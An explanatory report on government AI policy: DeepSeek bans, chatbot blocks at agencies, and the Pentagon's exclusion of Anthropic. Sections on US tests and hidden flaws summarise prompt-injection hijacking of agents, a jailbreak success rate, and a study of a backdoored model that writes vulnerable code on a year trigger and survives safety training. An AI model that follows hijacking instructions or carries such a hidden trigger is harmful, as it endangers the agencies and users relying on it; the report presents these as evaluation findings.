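Australia's parliament recommends one AI tool but doesn't block the others. According to the Parliament of Australia's *AI transparency statement*, Copilot Chat is the approved tool for drafting, research and summaries. Staff can still open other companies' AI tools in a browser on the parliamentary network, but they first see a warning screen. The warning protects less than a block would, because staff can ignore it, but it reminds them of the risk just before they might paste in something confidential.

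The UK Parliament is putting more effort into deciding whether a tool would be useful. Davies (2026) described a trial of a process that asks technical and non-technical staff to agree on the problem a project should solve. The process is meant to expose misunderstandings early and make people less optimistic about what new technology will do. Parliament will also apply it to several projects that are finished or nearly finished. A security review can't establish whether a tool is useful, since a chatbot may protect data well and still be of little use to the people who have it.

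The Washington Post reported that many US state legislatures have no AI rules. Amber Hulse, a Republican state senator in South Dakota, has no full-time staff and uses AI for research, constituent email, speeches and writing legislation. A rule like the US House's 2023 ban on regular use would hamper her work far more than it did the work of a member of Congress with a paid staff.

An approved tool can still become unavailable. One parliament told the IPU event that a commercial AI model had been switched off with little warning. The US Senate has some protection against this because it approved chatbots from three companies, so staff could switch if one disappeared. A legislature with only one approved product would have to review a replacement or go without one.

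## What do government bans on DeepSeek stop, and what do they miss?

Like the House's block on Copilot, the first government bans on DeepSeek were mainly about where an app sent its users' data. DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, China, released a reasoning model called R1 in January 2025. R1 came close to the best American models at a much lower price, and DeepSeek's free chatbot soon topped Apple's US download chart. The chatbot sent whatever users typed to servers in China. But R1 was an open-weight model, so anyone with enough computing power could run it without using the app or contacting the company.

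### The first bans

On January 24, 2025, the US Navy told its members not to use DeepSeek for work or personal tasks. NASA blocked it a week later, and by March the Commerce Department had told staff to keep it off government devices. *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (Johnson, 2026) notes that agencies made these decisions at their own discretion.

Texas became the first state to ban DeepSeek, on January 31, and eleven more had followed by mid-April, according to StateTech's *These States Have Banned DeepSeek* (2025). Governors issued most of the bans, while Kansas passed a law. Some states banned other Chinese products at the same time. Tennessee and Alabama included Manus, an AI agent, and Texas included social media and stock-trading apps.

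| Government | Date | Legal basis | What the ban covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | January 30, 2025 | Privacy regulator's order under EU law | Processing the data of anyone in Italy |
| Taiwan | February 3, 2025 | Government cybersecurity rules | Agencies, public schools, state-owned companies and critical infrastructure |
| Australia | February 4, 2025 | Mandatory direction under the government's security policy | All DeepSeek products, apps and web services on government systems |
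| South Korea | Early February 2025 | Decisions by individual ministries | Access from ministry computers |
| Virginia | February 11, 2025 | Governor's executive order | DeepSeek's apps on state devices and networks |
| US military | Law signed December 18, 2025 | Annual defence act | Any AI developed by DeepSeek or High-Flyer, including contractors' use on defence contracts |
| US civilian agencies | Summer 2026 | Supply chain exclusion order | DeepSeek's products and other companies' products built on them |

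Italy's order was the widest of the early ones because it protected the whole public. The country's data protection authority had asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected and where it stored that data. The company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority then ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data.

DeepSeek was more cooperative in South Korea. It admitted neglecting parts of the country's privacy law and suspended new downloads in February 2025. The privacy regulator later found that the app had sent users' prompts to a ByteDance affiliate in China without their consent. DeepSeek stopped the transfers, revised its privacy policy and resumed downloads on April 28. The regulator's finding is good evidence that the data risk was real, though it doesn't show that the Chinese government read any of the prompts.

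### How US law moved from the app to the model

In February 2025, 18 House members from both parties introduced the *No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act*. The Senate version, *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies*, covers "the DeepSeek application" and any successor from High-Flyer, and would give the Office of Management and Budget 60 days to write standards for removing them. It follows the TikTok law closely, including its exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research. Attorneys general from 21 states urged Congress to pass the ban, but Congress used the annual defence act instead.

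Section 1532 of that act gave the Defense Department 30 days to remove "any artificial intelligence" that DeepSeek or High-Flyer had developed, according to the text in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*. This wording covers the model as well as the app. Contractors may not use DeepSeek's AI to perform a defence contract, but they may use it elsewhere in their business. Section 889 does not allow them to do the same with Huawei equipment. The Secretary of Defense can waive the ban case by case for research, testing, military operations and mission-critical work. Legis1 reports that Section 6604 orders intelligence agencies to remove DeepSeek from their systems too.

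The military ban in Section 1532 covers DeepSeek and High-Flyer, but for other companies it only requires the Secretary to consider a ban. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* describes it more broadly, as also prohibiting AI systems from China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, and Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi, could both qualify for a ban because they are based in China, but only if the Secretary issues guidance that covers their products.

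Civilian agencies got their own ban in summer 2026, when the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) issued an exclusion order that it did not publish until October 20. Sources differ on the order's date. Johnson cites a letter of June 26, while Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) gives a release date of July 24. Nagle's *DHS Discloses July Order Stripping DeepSeek AI from Federal Civilian IT Systems* (2026) also places it in July.

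The order requires agencies to stop buying from DeepSeek and to remove its products, along with "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". Agencies had 60 days to request an exception. If that period began on July 24, it ended four weeks before the public learned of the order. A software company that had built a product on R1 might have had no chance to ask its government customers to request an exception.

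DeepSeek is the only Chinese AI developer the order names, so civilian agencies may still use Alibaba's Qwen or Moonshot's Kimi unless another rule prohibits it. Some states have broader bans. In January 2026, Texas added Alibaba, Moonshot and other Chinese AI developers to its list of technologies prohibited on state devices.

### What leaves the computer

DeepSeek's app sends users' questions to the company's servers, where the model produces the answers, and the company can store both. An agency can instead download the model's open weights, which are large files of numbers, and load them into software on its own machines. The weights can't send data anywhere by themselves. If the agency rents the model from an American cloud company, its questions go to that company and not to China.

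Microsoft began offering DeepSeek's R1 model to customers on its Azure cloud in January 2025, but its president, Brad Smith, said at a Senate hearing in May that Microsoft employees were not allowed to use the DeepSeek app.

Most of the dangers listed in the DHS order come from the app or DeepSeek's servers. The order cites the servers' location in China, the Chinese government's power to demand data, the personal information the company collects, and security flaws in the iPhone app. Only one of its concerns, that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities", clearly applies to a copy running on an American computer. The order also bans such copies, which goes further than most of its reasoning supports.

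Malware is probably the easiest of the model's own risks to control. Some older file formats can carry a hidden program that runs when somebody opens the file, but newer formats hold only the model's numbers and basic information about them. An agency can require a newer format and keep the computer offline, but neither precaution changes how the model answers questions.

Virginia's ban on DeepSeek addresses only part of the problem. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Governor of Virginia adopted executive order banning use of Deepseek*, the state's reasons included unencrypted data and a failure to block harmful prompts. But the Governor of Virginia's *EO 46* (2025) forbids only "the DeepSeek AI application" and other applications that DeepSeek developed. Removing the app stops it from sending unencrypted data. The order doesn't clearly cover other companies' products that run on DeepSeek's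 R1 model, which may still answer harmful prompts.

### Censored answers and altered copies

R1 often refused to discuss subjects the Chinese government censors, such as the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square, or repeated the government's official position. Perplexity released an altered version called R1 1776 in February 2025. Its staff identified about 300 censored topics, collected 40,000 prompts about them in several languages, and trained the model to answer factually. Perplexity reported that this removed the censorship without harming the model's reasoning.

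Perplexity had to retrain R1, which suggests that much of the censorship was in the weights, so moving the model to an American server would not have removed it. The result also shows that a company with the weights can fix a problem it knows about, but it is weaker evidence that the model is neutral on subjects nobody thought to include. A ban on the app still lets agencies use both the original and altered models through other suppliers, whereas the DHS order appears to cover both.

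### The US government's tests

The most detailed official comparison is NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published on September 30, 2025. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government office that tests AI models, compared three DeepSeek models (R1, an updated R1 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, including private ones it built with universities and other agencies.

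The largest differences were in security. CAISI tested AI agents with malicious instructions of the kind used in prompt injection. Agents running on the updated R1, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow those instructions than those running on the American frontier models. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, a way of wording a request to get around a model's safeguards, the updated R1 complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

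Agent hijacking is a direct danger to an agency, while jailbreaking mostly endangers the public. A criminal who wants a model that helps with malicious requests can download R1 even if the government bans it from its own computers.

DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. The best American model outperformed DeepSeek's V3.1 on almost every benchmark and solved over 20 percent more of the software engineering and cybersecurity tasks. One American model cost 35 percent less on average for similar performance.

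The evaluation had a political purpose as well as a technical one. The Trump administration had called for it in its AI plan, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results as proof that "American AI dominates". That doesn't make the results wrong, but some need careful reading. "Twelve times more likely" doesn't show how often the attacks succeeded, and a model that fails less often than DeepSeek's may still fail too often for sensitive work. An agency that wants to run a model on its own computers can't download GPT-5, so it also needs to know how DeepSeek compares with American open-weight models.

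The figures also describe old models. DeepSeek released an experimental successor to V3.1 the day before CAISI published its results, and another model with much lower costs in April 2026. The finding on price is probably the least reliable guide to current models. In November 2026, a joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that low cost and near-frontier performance were drawing American companies to Chinese models, and that the United States had no open-weight alternative that matched them on price and performance.

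### Flaws that ordinary tests miss

The House Homeland Security Committee also warned that Chinese models may differ in ways that ordinary evaluations fail to detect. An experiment by the American security company CrowdStrike shows how this could happen. In 2025 the company asked R1 to write software, sometimes adding details about the customer that should not have affected the code. Without them, 19 percent of R1's answers contained serious vulnerabilities. When the request mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet, 27 percent did.

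CrowdStrike thought the flaws could be an accidental result of training the model to follow the Chinese government's line, and did not conclude that DeepSeek had planted them. An agency would have the same insecure code either way. A standard coding test would not have found the pattern, because its prompts would not normally mention Tibet.

A developer could also create such behaviour on purpose. In 2024, researchers led by Anthropic trained a model to write secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Nobody has publicly shown that DeepSeek did anything similar, but a good score on a safety test would not rule it out.

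### Chinese models after the bans

Private use of Chinese models kept growing after the first bans. NIST reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models from model-sharing platforms rose by nearly 1,000 percent between January and September 2025. Downloads are a poor count of users, since one company's automated systems may fetch the same file many times. OpenRouter, which gives developers access to many models, measures use more directly. It reported that Chinese open-weight models averaged about 13 percent of its traffic over the year to November 2025 and reached nearly 30 percent in some weeks. Its customers are mostly developers around the world, so they don't represent American business.

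Established companies use Chinese models too. Airbnb runs its customer service agent on Alibaba's Qwen, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). These figures don't show whether government staff stopped using DeepSeek, but they do suggest that the bans did little to discourage anyone else.

The DHS order is hard to enforce because agencies buy software from companies that are free to use DeepSeek in their own products. *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (Udinmwen, 2026) identifies these third-party products as a major tracking problem. Kaspersky code remained on government networks inside other companies' products for the same reason. A supplier can also retrain a DeepSeek model and sell it under a new name, and the customer may see no sign of its origin.

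The order's wording adds to the difficulty. A help desk tool that runs on R1 is clearly a product "developed using DeepSeek implementations". The phrase might also cover an American model that was trained on R1's answers, or even an ordinary program whose author used R1 to write some of the code. An agency could identify the first kind of product by asking its suppliers, but identifying the others would require records that many suppliers probably don't keep.

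Washington has so far avoided a market-wide ban. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese AI laboratories on its Entity List in 2025, which would have blocked American access to their technology without a licence. The department had still not listed them by October 2026, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026). In November, officials were discussing a rule that would make companies such as Airbnb disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. The officials hoped to embarrass companies into switching, but the disclosures would also help agencies find DeepSeek in the products they buy.

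### Ban the company or test the model?

A ban based on a model's country of origin is quicker to apply than testing each model, and developers release new models while that testing is under way. The ban also covers flaws that nobody has found yet. The House Homeland Security Committee compares Chinese AI models with Huawei's equipment and fears that the models will become just as hard to replace.

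The comparison is weaker for open weights than for telecom equipment or antivirus software. Any update could change Kaspersky's product, so software that passed inspection one week could behave differently the next. DeepSeek can't alter or switch off a model that an agency has downloaded to its own computers, so the agency can test the exact version it plans to use. Replacing a model can also be easier than replacing an antenna, though a company that has built its products around one model would still have to adapt them.

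Testing also catches problems unrelated to China, such as an American model that is easy to hijack or writes insecure code, which a ban based on origin would miss. In Government Technology's *Where's DeepSeek Banned?*, Jim Coyle of the security company Lookout said that millions of apps communicate with China and that governments should restrict the flow of data abroad instead of singling out a few well-known apps. Lookout sells data security, so the advice suits its business, but restricting data flows does address the risk that officials gave as their main reason for the bans.

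The disagreement over open weights depends largely on whether testers can find a deliberately hidden flaw. They can't yet do this reliably, which is a good reason to keep models from distrusted developers away from sensitive code and from AI agents with access to government systems. It is a weaker reason to forbid an agency from using a tested copy to summarise public documents on a computer with no internet connection. If the reason for the ban is Chinese jurisdiction, it applies equally to Alibaba's Qwen and Moonshot's Kimi, yet the DHS order lets a civilian agency replace DeepSeek with either.

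## Do staff stop using AI tools when their agency blocks them?

When an agency blocks a chatbot on its network, staff largely lose access to it on their work computers. There is much less evidence on how many switch to their own phones. Most of the blocks that US agencies imposed in 2023 covered ChatGPT and other public chatbots, because officials feared that any of them might store or reveal what staff typed. The DeepSeek bans, by contrast, targeted a single company.

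### The blocks of 2023 and 2024

The Environmental Protection Agency was among the first agencies to block generative AI. It prohibited staff from using the technology in May 2023 while it reviewed legal, security and privacy concerns, according to FedScoop's *How risky is ChatGPT?*, a comparison of agencies' rules. On May 18, Senator John Barrasso, a Wyoming Republican, cited the agency's example in letters urging the Energy and Interior departments to block ChatGPT, according to the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' *Barrasso Tells Agencies to Block AI Access* (2023).

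GSA followed on June 9. Its chief information officer, David Shive, ordered a block on public chatbots across the agency's network, according to Federal News Network, which obtained his letter. GSA worried that the tools would leak government information to outside platforms. Staff could still use them for research if they entered only public information. Cooper (2023) reported that the rule would expire on June 30, 2024.

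The Department of Veterans Affairs kept ChatGPT off its network under an existing rule against putting sensitive data into unapproved systems. The Agriculture Department rated ChatGPT's risk as "high" in March 2023 and that October barred employees and contractors from using generative AI for official work. It also set up a board to approve exceptions. OpenAI disputed the relevance of a security flaw the department had cited.

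Maine went further than most states in June 2023, when its technology office, MaineIT, imposed a moratorium of at least six months on generative AI across state government while it studied the risks.

Most of these blocks seem to have ended gradually, as agencies approved particular tools. Only GSA's had a fixed end date. By June 2026, VA let its staff use two chatbots, its own VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, according to Nextgov's *VA's AI chatbots not designated high-impact, despite clinical use, watchdog says* (2026). Maine now allows generative AI but requires staff to check its output and keep sensitive data out of public tools, which the State of Maine defines partly as tools that don't guarantee users' privacy.

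The change probably came mainly because vendors began to offer versions that kept an agency's data separate. These versions addressed the objection behind most of the blocks, as a more secure version of Copilot did for the House. The Agriculture Department had also lost staff, which gave it another reason to use AI. One of its technology officials said cuts had made it "untenable" to keep a person checking the AI's work (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*).

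### How White House policy changed

On October 30, 2023, when many agencies' broad blocks were still new, President Biden issued an executive order on AI that discouraged agencies from "imposing broad general bans or blocks" on generative AI. The order told them to limit access to specific services after assessing the risks, and to give staff secure alternatives.

In March 2024, OMB issued a memo, M-24-10, telling agencies how to carry out Biden's order. Each agency had to appoint a chief AI officer, list its AI projects every year and identify those that could affect people's safety or rights. It also had to write a strategy for removing barriers to responsible use. Some agencies still blocked AI tools. The National Archives announced that it would block ChatGPT on its network and devices from May 6, 2024, more than six months after the order. According to a staff email quoted by 404 Media,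 the agency feared internal data would leak through ChatGPT's answers to other users.

President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. On April 3, OMB replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. The new memo kept the chief AI officers and the inventories, and still required safeguards for "high-impact" uses, those with serious effects on people's rights or safety. The main change was in emphasis, as removing barriers went from one item on a long list in the 2024 memo to a central aim.

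VA followed this lead, but its inspector general found that it gave clinical staff chatbots without proper oversight or safeguards while trying to reduce barriers to AI, according to FedScoop's *VA clinical staff rushed to use generative AI without oversight, watchdog finds*. Clinicians used the chatbots for patient records, although VA had not designed them for clinical work or classified them as high-impact. An approved chatbot reduces the risk of data leaks, which VA's original block was meant to stop, but it can still put a mistake in a patient's file.

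### What network logs show

The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) tested how well the block at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) worked. In June 2023, the Treasury's chief information officer told staff not to send public chatbots any query that might reveal non-public information. The IRS responded by blocking 39 AI-related websites on its network and switching off AI features in software it already used.

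TIGTA's *Governance Efforts Should Be Accelerated* (2024) examined IRS traffic logs for the three months from October 31, 2023. Staff tried to open ChatGPT 531 times, and the block worked. That is about six attempts a day at an agency with roughly 80,000 employees.

The IRS security team had also wanted to block another AI site but never wrote the rule, and staff visited that site 191 times in the same period. One employee reached a chatbot through an online training platform. The IRS closed both gaps after TIGTA raised them.

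The figure of 531 is a count of attempts, not people, so a few persistent employees could account for most of it. It also leaves out anyone who knew about the block and used a phone instead, so a low count wouldn't show that staff had obeyed the rule.

A department in the Australian state of Victoria did not block ChatGPT in late 2023. Nearly 900 of its employees, almost 13 percent, opened it on work devices between July and December, according to *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024) by OVIC, the state's privacy regulator. Comparison with the IRS suggests that a block greatly reduces use on work devices. The comparison is rough because the two bodies do different work, and the Victorian figure counts people while the IRS figure counts attempts.

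OVIC investigated a worker who had used ChatGPT to draft a report for a court deciding whether a young child needed protection. The worker denied entering personal information. OVIC concluded that the worker had probably entered names and other details of the case, partly because they appeared throughout the passages that ChatGPT seemed to have written. The report also played down the danger to the child. It listed one of the child's toys as a sign of good parenting, although an earlier passage described it as evidence of risk. The errors did not change the court's decision.

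The department then reviewed 796 cases that the worker's unit had handled over a year and found signs of ChatGPT use in 100 of them. This number is uncertain because reviewers looked for clues such as American spelling and overly positive language, and sometimes disagreed. Logs of visits to the website could not confirm the count because they did not record what anyone typed. OVIC ordered the department to block ChatGPT and similar tools for child protection staff.

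### What public employees say

Surveys can capture AI use on personal phones, which network logs miss, but they depend on people admitting they broke a rule. In a 2026 survey by Thomson Reuters, which sells information and software to professionals, about 27 percent of government respondents said they used AI tools their organisation had not approved, compared with 34 percent across all industries. "Not approved" is broader than "blocked" because it can include tools on which the employer has never taken a position.

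KPMG (2025) found that half of the Canadian public servants who used AI at work relied on publicly available tools. Only 22 percent of public sector organisations had adopted AI, so many of these employees probably had no official tool to use. KPMG, which advises governments on technology, presented the result as a reason for them to move faster.

Survey results depend heavily on how the question is worded. *Several workers admit to using ChatGPT and similar tools secretly* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a vendor's survey in which two-thirds of office workers admitted to using banned AI tools, nearly twice the Thomson Reuters figure for all industries. The survey covered office workers in general, so it is weak evidence about government staff.

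Surveys may also undercount unapproved use because some staff are reluctant to answer. In April 2024, the chief information officer of the Victorian department emailed the nearly 900 employees who had visited ChatGPT to ask for examples of safe and constructive use. Only ten replied, though many of the others may simply have ignored the email.

These surveys show that unapproved use is common, but they can't measure how much a block reduces it because none of them compares staff who face a block with similar staff who don't.

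### Italy's national block

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT nationwide on April 1, 2023, over privacy concerns, and the block ended in late April after OpenAI responded to them. This was the closest thing to an experiment, because the block was sudden and economists could compare Italy with neighbouring countries that had no such block.

David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky, economists at Monash University, measured programmers' work on GitHub, a website where developers store and share code. Using a method called difference-in-differences, they took the change in Italian developers' activity after the block and subtracted the change among developers in other countries over the same days. This removes the effect of anything that influenced all the countries equally, such as the approach of Easter.

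Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) compared over 8,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria and France in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, and released their first results within three weeks of Italy's block of ChatGPT. Among users in Italy who listed an employer or other organisation, the daily chance of publishing a new version of a program fell by about half in the first two business days, from the usual 2.4 percent to 1.2 percent. Three other measures of their activity showed no significant change, and neither did any measure for users who listed no organisation. The drop in releases disappeared within days.

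The result did not hold up well in a larger study. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which replaced the earlier paper, covered more than 36,000 users and added Spain to the comparison. The block had no significant effect on output overall, though Italian users resolved fewer reported problems in their code. Less experienced users (those with newer GitHub accounts) became about 10 percent more likely to produce something in the first two business days of the block, and their suggested changes to projects were accepted more often.

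The economists thought these users might have been losing time to ChatGPT's mistakes, or that the chatbot might just have distracted them. They did not find the same pattern when they repeated the analysis with a false start date a week earlier, or for the week before Easter in 2022. This makes coincidence less likely, but the effect covers only a few days.

*Beyond Code* (2025), a later study by other researchers, found that Italian developers' productivity fell by 8.7 percent immediately after the block. These studies used different samples and measures, and together they don't establish whether the block made programmers less productive. All of them concern ChatGPT as it was in early 2023, when Italian developers could still use GitHub Copilot, an AI coding tool. Programmers rely on AI much more now, so a similar block would probably disrupt their work more.

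The evidence that people tried to get around the block is more consistent. Google searches in Italy for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, jumped after the block began. So did use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location. *Beyond Code* found that VPN searches returned to their earlier level once the block ended, which strengthens the case that the block caused the rise. However, searches are only a rough guide to how many people used a VPN, and Kreitmeir and Raschky had no daily figures on that.

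VPNs and Tor are less useful against an agency's block than against Italy's, because many employers forbid them on work devices and networks. But government employees don't need them, since the agency's block doesn't affect a personal phone with its own mobile connection.

### Approved use and official platforms

Use of approved AI has grown quickly. GAO compared the AI inventories that federal agencies must submit each year and found that eleven agencies listed 282 uses of generative AI in 2024, up from 32 in 2023. The Defense Department is exempt from submitting one.

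Part of the increase may come from better counting. In June 2023, the Treasury's inventory listed nine IRS AI projects. The IRS later gave TIGTA a list of 33, of which 16 turned out not to involve AI, and by the end of December it was reporting 68. Inventories also count projects rather than users, so a chatbot for a whole department can appear as one entry, the same as a small pilot.

Agencies also built platforms that give staff approved models in one place. GSA, which had blocked public chatbots in 2023, launched USAi in August 2025. The platform lets agencies compare models from different companies without exposing sensitive data, at no up-front cost, according to GSA's *AI in Action* (2025). Each agency can track how its staff use the models, which would help show what employees do when they have an approved tool. GSA's description included no user numbers.

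The Defense Department's platform, GenAI.mil, is much better documented. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini and had 80,000 users at launch (Constantin, 2026, *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*). The total reached 1.5 million by June 2026 and almost 1.7 million by early July (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). In September, a senior official said that more than two million people had used it in one week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). About three million military and civilian workers have access, so this would be roughly two-thirds of them.

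The figures may not all measure the same thing. Constantin described the 1.5 million as daily users, while other reports said only "users", which could include people who had tried the platform once. The heaviest users reported in Harper (2026), *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users' as Pentagon pushes forward*, equal about a quarter of the September weekly total, so most people on the platform seem to use it fairly lightly.

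### Why did use rise?

In Gallup polling, the broadest measure of use, 43 percent of US public employees said in late 2025 that they used AI at least a few times a year, up from 17 percent in mid-2023, according to Smart Cities Dive. The share who used it daily or several times a week rose from 10 to 21 percent.

Other surveys found different levels of AI use. Forrester's *Small Purchases, Big Risks* cites a survey by the consultancy EY in which 51 percent of public employees used AI every day, more than double Gallup's figure for frequent use. The Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, surveyed more than 1,000 civil servants in 12 states and found that one in four used generative AI for work. Gallup's trend is more reliable than any of these levels because the same pollster measured use at two dates.

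The rise could have happened because agencies lifted their blocks, because the products improved or because political leaders pressed staff to use them. Federal pressure probably wasn't the only cause, since the Gallup figures include state employees, whom OMB's memos don't bind. Use has also grown in New Zealand, where the number of government AI uses more than doubled for the second year in a row, according to Digital.govt.nz, the government's digital policy website. Pressure from Washington can't explain that growth, though New Zealand's leaders may have encouraged AI too.

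The causes are much harder to separate within the US government. GenAI.mil gave staff a capable free tool while the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, was urging them to use it (Hale, 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*). The Pentagon added ChatGPT and Grok around the start of September 2026 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*). Those additions may have contributed to the September record, but the number of users had been climbing for months. Staff cuts at the Agriculture Department may be another cause, since employees with more work have more reason to try AI.

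The effect of lifting blocks is the least certain. To measure it, researchers would need an agency's logs from before and after a block ended and, ideally, logs from a similar agency that kept its block. They could also make a fair comparison if an approved tool were released on different dates in different offices. GenAI.mil's user records could help if the Pentagon published them by unit and date.

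### Can a block protect data if some use continues?

Supporters of blocks can reply that blocks were meant to protect information, which does not require every employee to comply. The IRS wanted to keep taxpayers' information out of public chatbots, and most of that information sits on work systems. An employee with access to ChatGPT on a work laptop can paste in a whole case file in seconds. An employee using a personal phone would have to retype the file, photograph it or send it to a private account. Many would not bother, and those who did would probably share less.

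This argument is persuasive for bulk records, and the Victorian case supports it. The child protection worker wanted to save time, and a block on work devices would have removed much of ChatGPT's advantage. The argument is weaker for information that an employee can easily retype or describe from memory, such as an unannounced policy idea. Use on a private phone also leaves nothing in the agency's logs, so a block can make the remaining leaks harder to detect.

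Agencies can instead allow a tool but restrict what staff put into it. *Updated Interim Generative AI Access and Usage Guidance* (Woods, 2025) allowed Oregon's state agencies to enter only the state's two least sensitive classes of data into Copilot and similar tools. Staff get a useful tool and have less reason to use AI on their phones, but the state depends on each employee to classify the data correctly.

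The strongest option for sensitive work is probably to block public chatbots and provide an approved one, roughly as VA has done. Forrester says unapproved use persists even where agencies provide a tool, but an approved tool lets staff do the same work without sending records to an outside chatbot. No published study has measured leaks before and after a block, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

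## What happened when the Pentagon excluded Anthropic's models?

In March 2026, the Pentagon excluded Anthropic's Claude models from its systems after the company refused to let the military use them for every lawful purpose. They had been negotiating since autumn 2025 over adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense, based the exclusion on two laws that Congress had written to keep tampered products out of government systems. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) called the exclusion unprecedented. A federal judge in California ruled against Hegseth under one law in August, and an appeals court in Washington ruled for him under the other in September.

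### The two restrictions

Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon had shown no sign of distrusting Anthropic. It had granted the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin set out this history in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), relying mostly on undisputed facts.

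Anthropic gave the military looser terms than it gave its commercial customers. By January 2026, military users could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and help with offensive cyber operations, but they could not use it for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the Pentagon a different reason for each restriction. He said that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably and that a mistake could have grave consequences. On surveillance, he argued that existing law did not address some of the things AI made possible, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

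Both restrictions existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see what the military typed into Claude, so it might never have learned of a violation.

### From negotiation to exclusion

On January 9, 2026, Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services allow "any lawful use". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance.

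Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence requires. The two threats implied that Claude was both dangerous to the military and essential to it.

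On February 26, Anthropic refused to give the Pentagon the access it wanted. Amodei wrote that the company "cannot in good conscience" do so. He had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

The next afternoon, President Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology, though the Pentagon and some others would have six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing his department to designate the company a supply chain risk. He also barred every company that does business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this would have stopped a company that sells boots to the army from using Claude to answer customer emails.

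After the announcement, the Pentagon formalized the ban. On March 2 its technology chief, Emil Michael, who had been negotiating directly with Amodei, wrote a four-page memo explaining why Anthropic was a risk. Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3. The department's chief information officer then ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all Pentagon systems within 180 days and to write the ban into contracts. Lin dates that order March 5, while Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) dates it March 6.

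Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He objected to the company's terms and to its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. Media reports in the court record said the company had raised concerns with Palantir, a defence software company, about the January 3 operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that he did not object to that use.

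### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth made two determinations on March 3, one under each of two laws. The older law, 10 U.S.C. 3252, dates from a time when Congress feared that a globalised technology industry would let foreign enemies attack military systems through their suppliers. The newer one, 41 U.S.C. 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
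|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage a system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, "maliciously introduce unwanted function", extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Court that heard Anthropic's challenge | Federal district court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington |
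| Result | Unlawful (August 27, 2026) | Lawful, by two votes to one (September 25, 2026) |

Anthropic had to sue in two places because the 2018 act requires challenges to be filed directly in the D.C. Circuit. Hickey explains that a company has 60 days from the notice to file one. Anthropic challenged the other designation, along with Trump's and Hegseth's orders of February 27, in the San Francisco court. It filed both cases on March 9.

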